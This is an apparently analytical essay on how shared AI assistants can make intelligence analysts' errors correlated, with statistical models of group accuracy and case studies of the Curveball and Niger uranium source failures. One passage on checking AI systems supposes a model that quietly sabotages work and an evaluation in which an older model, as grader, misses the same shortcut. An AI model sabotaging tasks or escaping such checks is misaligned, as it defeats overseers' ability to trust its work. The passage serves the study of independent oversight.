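# Keeping AI-assisted analysts from relying on the same sources and making the same errors

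## What analysts do, where AI assistants enter, and why separate judgments matter

Intelligence analysis turns scattered, incomplete and sometimes deceptive information into a written judgment for someone who has to make a decision. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes it as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so both rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and to do part of the interpretation. The service recruits informants, takes satellite photographs and intercepts messages, and the analyst weighs the information it collects. The finished written judgment, with its evidence, is called an assessment.

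Governments have long guarded against error by having several people, often in different agencies, reach judgments separately and then compare them. Legislatures and inspectors depend on the same idea when they check an agency, as do outside testers when they check an AI system. Analysts increasingly work with AI assistants, meaning language models, usually with search, that find, summarise or draft material. If everyone consults the same assistant, even a good one, comparing their judgments may lose much of its value. This worry is only partly new, since agencies sometimes relied on a single source long before language models existed.

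### From a question to an assessment

Suppose a defence secretary wants to know whether a foreign state is about to deploy a new missile near a border. Collectors gather an informant's report, some satellite photographs, an intercepted call and a local news story. The traditional scheme for this work is the intelligence cycle of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion piece on the national-security site The Cipher Brief, traces that scheme to a time when information was scarce and hard to reach.

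Processing means translating the call, labelling the photographs and filing everything where an analyst can find it. The analyst searches the files, decides what deserves attention, and then evaluates the sources. This includes checking whether the informant saw the missile or heard about it from someone else, and whether the news story came from the same informant. If it did, the analyst has only one report. Much of the reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories traced back to one informant, codenamed Curveball.

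After sorting the evidence, the analyst sets out rival explanations (a deployment, an exercise, a bluff staged for the satellites), weighs each against the reports and drafts a judgment with a stated level of confidence. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the US government's National Intelligence University, describes this work as the core of the job and calls it sensemaking, which includes raising dissent as well as building consensus.

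Colleagues and managers review the draft, and on large questions other agencies do too. In the United States, the most formal product of this joint review is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, produces it for the whole intelligence community. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the agencies first receive terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies then coordinate it, which can take a long time. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* adds that the agencies' representatives go through the text line by line.

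According to an account on the site OODA Loop, work on one such estimate began in October 2006 with roundtables to settle the terms of reference. Drafters from across the community contributed, and a draft went out the following May, before several days of coordination meetings. Officers from the National Clandestine Service, the FBI and other collecting bodies checked whether the text used their sources properly, and analysts could register dissents. Two outside experts read the final version, and the text highlighted their reactions. The heads of the 16 agencies approved the estimate on 21 June, more than eight months after work began. Daily reporting moves much faster and involves fewer people.

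The value of this procedure comes from differences among the participants that exist before the meetings begin. A declassified CIA paper on estimates emphasizes drawing managers and drafters from many agencies, so that the process reflects some of the community's differing perspectives. Declassified CIA material also lists excluding policymakers from the analysis and coordination as one safeguard of an estimate's integrity. But coordination pushes participants towards a single wording. If they arrive with the same reading of the same few reports, they have little to debate when they go through the estimate line by line.

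### Where the assistants act

As recently as 2024, many analysts had little access to generative AI at work. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), found that managers had banned it or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. The report treated this caution as a mistake, and SCSP is a US policy group that presses for faster adoption.

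Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described a very different position at an SCSP event on 9 April 2026. He said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. In the coming years, he said, AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analysis platforms would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. These standards are the written rules for sound analysis, chiefly the nine in a directive known as ICD 203. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, but he also said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the agency would treat the tools as an "autonomous mission partner".

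Accounts of that first report disagree about how much the machine did. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary, calls it "AI-assisted". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. The date is also unclear. Defense One's wording suggests 2025, while Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* says only "recently". The machine's role matters more than the date because it determines whether an analyst contributed a separate judgment, for example by choosing the sources and rewriting the text.

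The push has grown since April. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered the agencies to buy AI faster and work more closely with companies. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, planned to reorganise from October, with a mission centre for AI. The CIA's director, Ratcliffe, went further than Ellis in accepting risk, though not in the role he gave machines. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He also insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow".

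AI assistants are most established at the start of the process. The Cipher Brief describes a National Security Agency programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort through millions of intercepts and read only the relevant ones. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large volumes of news, social media and other open material, and includes a chatbot that analysts can question. At the SCSP summit, two retired CIA executives, Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost, described AI that triages incoming data and runs semantic search, which matches a query's meaning as well as its words.

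All of these tools effectively determine what an analyst sees first. Their influence on what the analyst then thinks is harder to observe. Pfaff argues that generative AI has moved "upstream" of the analysis, because it helps frame the problem and lays out the options before anyone has reached a conclusion. A human colleague does that too, but the same assistant can do it repeatedly for every analyst in the building.

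Drafting and checking come later, and Ellis was mostly describing plans for them. If the same model helps write the key judgments and then checks the draft against the standards, the check may not catch what the model missed while drafting.

Coordination has changed much less. According to the Cipher Brief piece, an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies, source validation or approval. So analysts use the assistants mainly while forming their own views, and the steps that expose disagreement are still done by people, slowly. Sixteen agencies could follow every coordination rule and still be comparing drafts that began with the same search. Some work may skip the comparison altogether. According to the same piece, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

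### The case for adoption

SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence* argues that AI is essential because collection is growing faster than human analysts can process it. This argument is stronger than it may look to someone worried about independence, because analysts who can read only a small part of what arrives already work from a narrow selection, and keeping them apart doesn't get the unread reports read. A tool that reads everything, in every language, could in principle widen the evidence. Advocates also expect AI to free officers from routine sifting, leaving more time for critical thinking and mentoring juniors.

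Agencies also face competition from foreign services and from everyone else who sells or gives away analysis. On the first, an intelligence officer from US Indo-Pacific Command argued at the SCSP summit that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it. On the second, William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, pointed in *Agile Analysis* (2023) to private firms that could collect signals from space. He called the changing commercial and technological landscape a challenge unlike any since the creation of the US intelligence community after the Second World War. By September 2026 he was warning more bluntly, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, that without radical change the agencies may become obsolete before they know it. He proposes investments and policy changes to rebuild the craft around software.

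The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* starts from the same premise, that decision-makers can already get AI-generated insights on demand, and concludes that rigorous method is what the agencies still have to offer. The argument is persuasive because a minister who finds the agency too slow will ask a chatbot instead, and then nobody will have evaluated the sources.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* objects to using AI merely to speed up the old intelligence cycle, which took hold just after the Second World War, when information was scarce and expert labour concentrated. It argues that the bigger opportunity now is to reconsider the whole structure. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), in the CIA's journal, favours teams of people and AI systems with different skills. Either idea could keep judgments separate or merge them, depending on how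 an agency carried it out.

Most of the case for AI assistants, however, is about speed and coverage. McCool measured success by scalability and completeness. An agency could improve on both while its analysts came to agree too readily, and a reviewer who graded one assessment at a time would see only good work. Pfaff similarly fears that AI will drive analysts "toward the most common or mainstream interpretations", against the profession's rules on dissent, but bases this on theories of cognition rather than measurements. Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that such pressures rarely show up as immediate error. The essay is about digital platforms in general, but it gives a reason why the damage from AI might go unnoticed.

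Pfaff recommends using several AI models alongside human judgment. The CIA may end up with several for a different reason. Ellis said the agency was looking to diversify among vendors so that no single company could constrain its use of AI. Buying from several vendors provides independent judgment only to the extent that their models make different mistakes.

### Why a check has to be separate

An overseer's approval is informative only if the overseer could have found the fault. Suppose the agency in the missile example concludes that no deployment is coming, and a legislative committee asks its staff to review the assessment. The staff have security clearances, no stake in the answer and a login to the agency's own search assistant. They ask it the same question and get the same dozen reports that the analysts got. The assistant ranks a thirteenth report, from an engineer at the launch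 site, too low for them to see it. The staff find the assessment fair and well sourced. Although they were honest and careful, the committee has learned little from their review, and it would learn no more from an inspector general who used the same assistant.

The same thing can happen when analysts check an AI system. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to test whether a new model will quietly sabotage some kinds of work. To save time, the firm has the developer's previous model write the test cases and grade the transcripts. If both models learned from similar data to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, the older one won't write a test for it or mark it down. The firm is legally and financially independent, but its verdict on that shortcut is close to the developer's own.

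In both cases the checker and the checked agree, but how reassuring that is should depend on how they came to agree. Suppose two analysts answer a yes-or-no question on which either answer was equally likely beforehand, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They agree in 68 cases out of 100 and are right in 64 of those, so their agreement is correct about 94% of the time. If both instead take the answer from one assistant that is also right 80% of the time, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing. If they borrow the assistant's answer on half the questions and work separately on the rest, their agreement is correct about 86% of the time. Neither analyst has become less accurate, but a reader who still treats their agreement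 as 94% reliable is now overconfident.

Sharing evidence is not a fault in itself. If a sharp photograph shows the missile on its launcher, ten analysts who look at it should agree. Their confidence still rests on one photograph, and having ten analysts protects only against someone misreading it. If the missile is a plywood decoy, all ten may be wrong. A useful test is whether the analysts would have reached the same answer if any one input had been missing or false. They probably would if an informant, a photograph and an intercept arrived by separate routes and support the same conclusion, in which case the evidence warrants their agreement. But if every draft relies on one report or one assistant's summary, their shared answer probably depends on that input. This is an example of convergence, in which judgments become more alike, whether or not they become more accurate.

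The two look identical on the page because both produce a unanimous text. To tell them apart, a reader needs the source lineage, which is the chain from each report back to whoever first observed or asserted what it says. The reader also needs a record of what each analyst had concluded, and with which tools, before the first meeting. Pfaff's proposal that analysts mark the AI's contributions and describe the prompts behind them would supply part of that record.

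## Why a group can get worse while each member gets better

When two analysts borrow answers from the same assistant, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In a larger group, every member can become more accurate while the group's joint answer becomes less accurate. Whether that happens depends on how much error the assistant removes and how much of the remaining error everyone shares.

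### Votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. A group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

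When nine independent analysts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, because it fails only when at least five of them are wrong on the same question. If all nine instead copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each analyst improves by ten percentage points, but the group's accuracy falls from about 90% to 80% because they all make the same errors.

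Few analysts would copy the assistant on every question, so the table below assumes that each analyst copies it on a random share of questions and judges the rest alone. It also assumes that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the analysts' own.

| Share of answers copied | Each analyst is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 71% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 72% | 89.6% |
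| 50% | 75% | 83.0% |
| All | 80% | 80.0% |

Light use of the assistant helps a little here. The harm starts when analysts copy it often enough that its mistakes become the majority answer. When the assistant is wrong, only analysts who judged alone can be right, and 70% of them are. Once analysts copy more than about 29% of their answers, each is more likely to be wrong than right on the questions the assistant gets wrong, and adding analysts makes a wrong majority more likely. A very large group then ends up only as accurate as the assistant.

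*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a general form of this threshold for voters who sometimes follow an "opinion leader", and relates copying to correlation. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, and each voter copies the leader with probability π, the correlation between any two votes is π². Analysts who copy half their answers from the leader therefore have votes correlated at 0.25, well above the correlation of about 0.08 at which Condorcet's guarantee fails for voters who are right 70% of the time.

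Keeping analysts apart doesn't make their votes independent. People who never speak to one another may still share evidence, concepts and methods, or even a hot and noisy room, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer on nine questions in ten, and each analyst is right 75% of the time on those. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading and each analyst is right only 25% of the time. Their average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of nine analysts is right about 86% of the time, and adding more analysts can't raise that above 90%.

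A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact value of that limit on a group's accuracy. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which shared circumstances make members more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, correlation between members only slows the majority's approach to certainty of being right. For a large group, an assistant's average accuracy therefore matters less than how often it leads most of its users to be wrong on the same question.

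### Estimates

Analysts also estimate quantities, such as how many missile launchers a state owns. Suppose n analysts each estimate such a quantity, none tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors all have the same variance v (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between any two analysts' errors.

To find the error of their average, add up the n errors, square the total and divide by n². The square contains n squared errors, each averaging v, and n(n − 1) products of two different analysts' errors, each averaging rv. The variance of the pooled error is therefore

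(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is zero, this is v/n, and ten analysts cut the variance to a tenth. If r is positive, the pooled variance never falls below rv, however many analysts join. Setting the expression equal to v/m and solving for m gives the number of fully independent analysts who would do as well:

effective number of independent judgments = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand analysts are worth just under five independent ones. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which calls such upper bounds "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) found the result surprising enough to offer a geometric explanation of why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little.

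Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the pooled-variance formula is still useful when judges differ in their variances and in their correlations with one another. It gives the average result over all groups of a given size if one uses the average variance and the average covariance. They applied it to 1968 to 2023 data from a survey of professional forecasters in the United States. The forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At a correlation of 0.80, any number of growth forecasters is worth at most 1.25 independent ones. Averaging five to ten forecasters captured most of the benefit.

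Nearly all of those forecasts predate AI assistants, so a fair test of an assistant can't assume that people were independent before they used it. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because a shock that no forecaster could foresee makes all of them wrong at once.

Shared evidence may be the larger cause. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models judges who all see the same clues, weigh them in their own ways and make some random errors. In this model, the correlation between the clues is central to how closely the judges' estimates correlate. If a dozen reports repeat one another, two analysts can weigh them differently and still arrive at nearly the same estimate. An assistant that narrows the set of reports could therefore make analysts' estimates more alike even if they ignored its opinions.

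### A worked example with assumed numbers

If ten analysts each have an error variance of 1 and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the variance of their average is (1/10) × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.28. If an assistant halves each analyst's variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation to 0.8, the variance of their average rises to (0.5/10) × (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 0.41. The effective number of independent judgments drops from about 3.6 to 1.2.

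If a variance of 1 means a typical error of 10 launchers, each analyst's typical error falls from 10 launchers to about 7, but the typical error of their average rises from 5.3 to 6.4.

Each analyst's error can be split into a part that all ten analysts share and a part private to each. The assistant lowers the variance of the private part from 0.8 to 0.1 but raises the variance of the shared part from 0.2 to 0.4. Averaging ten estimates removes nine-tenths of the private variance and none of the shared variance. The assistant therefore mostly reduces variance that averaging would have removed anyway, while doubling the variance that averaging can't remove.

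The ten estimates would mislead a reader because the typical spread between them shrinks from about 9 launchers to about 3 while their average gets worse. The spread shrinks because only private errors make analysts disagree. Data on real panels also support some caution about close agreement, since Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well their panel performs. The same study complicates the simple model, because some of the experts' percentage errors were enormous, and because greater dependence between their central estimates went with worse statistical accuracy but smaller percentage errors.

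To break even at the higher correlation, the assistant would have to cut each analyst's variance to 0.28/0.82, or about 0.34. Halving isn't enough, and the cut has to be nearly two-thirds. In general, the group gains only if

new variance / old variance < (1 + (n − 1) × old r) / (1 + (n − 1) × new r).

The effect depends on the size of the group. With the correlations in this example, halving the variance helps a group of two or three analysts but hurts any larger group. For a very large group to benefit, the variance would have to fall below a quarter of its old value. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* similarly finds that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, while a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors are least correlated. So an assistant could be worth buying for a two-person desk but not for an agency that wants many desks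 to check each other.

### What disagreement is worth

The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that is often cited in favour of diverse groups. Page's *Leveraging Diversity* states that crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Crowd error is the squared error of the group's average estimate, average error is the mean of the members' squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance of their estimates from the group's average. Page illustrates the identity with Francis Galton's data on guesses at the weight of a steer, where the average error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd error was only 0.6.

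The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of numbers. Suppose the true count of launchers is 50 and two analysts say 40 and 64. Their average is 52, so the crowd error is 4 (2 squared), which equals an average squared error of 148 minus a diversity of 144. With an assistant, they say 55 and 57. Each analyst is now off by half as much, and the average squared error drops to 37. But diversity drops to 1, so the crowd error rises to 36, and their average is off by six launchers instead of two.

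More disagreement does not necessarily make a group more accurate. If the same two analysts had said 20 and 84, diversity would have been 1,024, about seven times as high, but their average would still have been 52. The extra disagreement would have come entirely from larger individual errors, without improving the group's estimate. An agency could raise its diversity score in the same way by telling its analysts to be contrary or setting an assistant to give random answers.

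The identity also depends on measuring error by its square, which penalises large misses heavily. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Error of Crowds*, objected that averaging looks good because of that choice, and that arguing over differences is not the same process as averaging them. The objection has some merit in intelligence work. If one analyst places a missile in the northern bunker and another places it in the southern one, the average is a point between the bunkers, where neither analyst thinks the missile is.

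Agencies seldom vote or average their analysts' judgments. Analysts work towards a common text by arguing, and one who notices that a missile is a plywood decoy may persuade the rest. This makes independent judgment even more valuable than it would be under voting or averaging. If each of ten analysts has a 20% chance of spotting the decoy, and they look independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 89%. If all ten see only what one assistant shows them, that chance could be as low as 20%.

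### Bias that everyone shares

The calculations so far assumed that no one's estimates were systematically too high or too low. Without that assumption, Page gives the expected squared error as the squared bias of the group, plus the average variance divided by n, plus the average covariance multiplied by (n − 1)/n. Adding people shrinks the variance term but does not change the bias term.

If an assistant leads every user to count six launchers too few, the average of a thousand users will also be about six too low. In the worked example, that bias would raise the typical error of the pooled estimate from 6.4 launchers to 8.8. The spread between analysts would not change, so comparing their drafts would not reveal the bias. An agency can find and correct a steady bias by checking many past estimates against the truth, but intelligence services often learn the truth late or never.

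### When convergence is harmless or good

Suppose the assistant fixes only private errors, such as mistranslations and arithmetic mistakes, and cuts the variance they cause from 0.8 to 0.3. The pooled variance falls from 0.28 to 0.23, but the correlation between analysts doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 only because less private error is left. A rising correlation is therefore a reason to look for new shared errors, but it doesn't by itself show that there are any.

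Convergence can also be good when the assistant is much better than the people using it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the choice between advising a person and combining separate human and AI judgments. When the AI is more accurate, people who accept its advice freely can do better than the combination, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. When the human is more accurate, the combination can do better. Assistance can also make errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help with cancer diagnosis made individuals more accurate and their remaining mistakes less similar.

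Economists and computer scientists have debated a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate for each user individually, and even without an unusual shock. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later bounded the loss in a more general version of that model at a factor of two, which they regard as close to optimal. That bound is more reassuring for the job markets that inspired the model, where many firms each need a decent candidate, than for a government that needs one correct answer about a missile.

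The best defence of a shared tool is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They accept that several different algorithms provide more information than one of the same quality, but point out that a single tool could combine them and do at least as well. An agency could in principle give everyone one assistant that pools many separate models and searches, though Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether this is feasible in practice. The pooled models might also make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

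## How many reports on Iraq's weapons came to rest on one source

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The agencies based this judgment largely on reports that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile laboratories. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and found no such laboratories.

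Two official inquiries found that the claim about the laboratories came mostly from one man, Curveball, to whom US intelligence had no direct access. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported this in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and the Silberman-Robb Commission, whose inquiry President Bush ordered, did so in its *Case Study* (2005). The error is an example of source collapse, in which reports that look separate rest on one origin.

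### One man and about a hundred reports

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum. Germany's Federal Intelligence Service handled him, according to a timeline in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, though the commission called it only a "foreign liaison service". According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he described seven mobile production units at six sites and said three had begun making agent. He also claimed he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

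German officers questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected human intelligence for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the service sent out almost 100 reports from him. The Germans refused to give the Americans direct access to him, saying he would not speak to Americans.

The Pentagon's collectors didn't try to check him. They told the commission that they were only a "conduit", and that if analysts believed the information, the source was validated. But the analysts had little more than the text of the reports, so they could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically plausible. They decided that it was, and the estimate described him as a defector "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his story was plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought that someone had vouched for the man.

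The agencies' wording also became more certain. In December 2000, they attributed the claim to "a single source" and wrote that they could not confirm production. By October 2001, CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the capability. Yet Curveball's information had not changed in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times.

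Repetition may have made one source look like several. The commission observed that daily reports on one topic can seem to confirm one another even when they all come from the same source. Analysts could not tell from most CIA reports whether a series came from one informant or several.

### What the corroboration amounted to

The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. The commission identified four people behind the claim.

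| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA recalled them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Pentagon's collectors declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | US agencies could not learn who had supplied the information |

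One measure of this imbalance is the effective number of sources, which is the number of equally used sources that would give the same concentration. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share of the reports. For these four sources, it is about 1.06. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the reports, but it describes the evidence better than "multiple" does.

The third source should not have been in the estimate. The Pentagon's collectors had warned that he was a fabricator, but they neither recalled his report nor attached the warning to it. To connect the two, an analyst had to remember the warning and recognise that the report came from him. By July 2002 his claim was back in finished intelligence, and from there it went into the estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council. A Pentagon official who knew about the warning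 attended the meetings that reviewed the speech but did not realise that one of its claims came from this man.

The CIA also believed it had physical and documentary support. In December 2002, an aide to Deputy Director John McLaughlin wrote in a memo that technical intelligence showed that facilities Curveball had described existed, and that UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation". A CIA operations officer had already objected that such details showed only that Curveball had been to the places, and that some of his knowledge could have come from public sources.

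The memo also said that US contractors had replicated the design, with the comment "it works". *US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity by Iraq*, by the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg, questioned that claim. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that Leitenberg later concluded the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. If he is right, the memo's evidence for Curveball's story included drawings based on that story.

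After the invasion, coalition forces found two suspicious trailers, which the CIA cited in May 2003 as evidence of a hidden weapons programme. When officials showed Curveball photographs of them, he identified components like those he had described. The trailers seemed to confirm his account, even though their identification relied partly on him. The Iraq Survey Group later found that they were almost certainly designed to make hydrogen.

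### Where the warnings stopped

The first doubts about Curveball arose in May 2000, when a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to help establish whether he had been exposed to a germ agent. The tests were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The officer mentioned these concerns informally. They reached CIA operations supervisors by email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech.

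In early 2001, the Germans reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. The CIA shared this with its own weapons analysts but not with other agencies. The same year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception and speculated that the wall might be temporary. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

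The bluntest warning came around the time the estimate appeared, when a CIA division chief asked a German representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that his service would deny this publicly. The division chief says he passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the claim.

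At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, an operations officer from the same division argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. McLaughlin's aide, who regarded the analyst as the leading expert on the case, wrote a memo the next day that played down the doubts.

Accounts conflict over whether senior officials were warned. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin before the speech and mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before. McLaughlin did not remember such a warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The commission concluded that the criticism became less pointed as people wrote it down and passed it upwards. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about it, though he spent days before the speech trying to remove doubtful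 claims.

Decisive proof came only after the war. Curveball's former supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, and travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Analysts who argued that the agency should admit it had been duped lost their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

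### Judgments built on earlier judgments

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used "layering" to mean building an assessment mainly on previous judgments, without substantial new reporting. The committee considered layering legitimate and often useful. It becomes misleading when analysts do not carry the uncertainty of earlier judgments into later ones.

Analysts built the estimate's claims about chemical weapons this way. They first treated a certain type of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. When they saw such trucks at ammunition depots, they judged that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons. From these movements, they judged that Iraq had restarted production and had a stockpile of up to 500 tons, much of it added in the previous year.

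Suppose each of these three steps had an 80% chance of being right if the previous one was. The chance that all three were right would be about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but a reader who saw only the last step might think it was 80% likely to be right.

The first layer was also weak because satellites photographed suspected weapons sites far more often in 2002 than before, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. Some of the increased activity they saw may have been due only to the larger number of pictures. After the war, imagery specialists concluded that the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

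Analysts also layered judgments about one type of weapon on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports led them to reverse course, because they reasoned that a state hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The estimate presented the two judgments separately, so a reader could easily have taken them as independent signs of the same intention, even though both were weaker if Curveball was lying.

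### Uranium from Niger

The second case began with three reports that one foreign intelligence service gave the CIA between October 2001 and March 2002. They described an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq, and the second report contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau was sceptical from the start, partly because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines.

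Other reports then seemed to support the claim. Earlier reporting had shown that an Iraqi ambassador planned a trip to Niger in 1999, which was consistent with the claim but wasn't evidence of a sale. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former US ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but said an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium. The CIA officer who handled Wilson's report thought this somewhat confirmed the foreign service's reporting, while a State Department analyst thought the report supported his bureau's doubts.

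In November 2002, a French official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Days later, the US Navy reported that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. Defense officers who looked inside in December saw only what appeared to be bales of cotton, but their findings did not come out until 10 February 2003. In the meantime, the Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the Navy's claim in a background paper.

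The most important apparent confirmation came from Britain, whose government published a dossier in September 2002 stating that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The CIA's deputy director told senators that the British had "stretched" the point, and the agency had a similar line removed from a speech by President Bush in October. Yet Bush made the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, attributing it to the British government. Two officials who had discussed the draft agreed that, for secrecy, it was better to cite public British information than classified American intelligence. But the attribution made it sound as though a second government had confirmed the claim.

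In circular reporting, one claim comes back through several channels and people mistake it for independent confirmation. The commission warned that intelligence services risk this when they share reports without identifying the sources. It believed Western services had seemed so unanimous about Iraq partly because they shared so much intelligence.

The US government had a chance to trace the Niger claim to its origin before the address. On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the alleged sale. A State Department analyst quickly noticed an odd stamp on them, which also appeared on an accompanying paper about an implausible military campaign involving Iraq and Iran. A CIA office filed its copy without passing it on, and the agency's analysts did not ask for the documents because they believed they already had the verbatim text.

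When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies of the documents from the United States, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. Among other mistakes, one document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Senate committee found the same wrong weekday in the foreign service's reports, which the CIA had held since at least March 2002. This was a strong clue that the reports and the documents had a common origin. The CIA eventually concluded that the original reporting was based on the forgeries, and recalled all three reports in April 2003.

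Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, judged the claim that Iraq had sought uranium to be well-founded. It found that Britain had intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, and that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The review did not find conclusive evidence that Iraq had bought any. The CIA, by contrast, had decided in June 2003 that it no longer had enough reporting besides the forged documents to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

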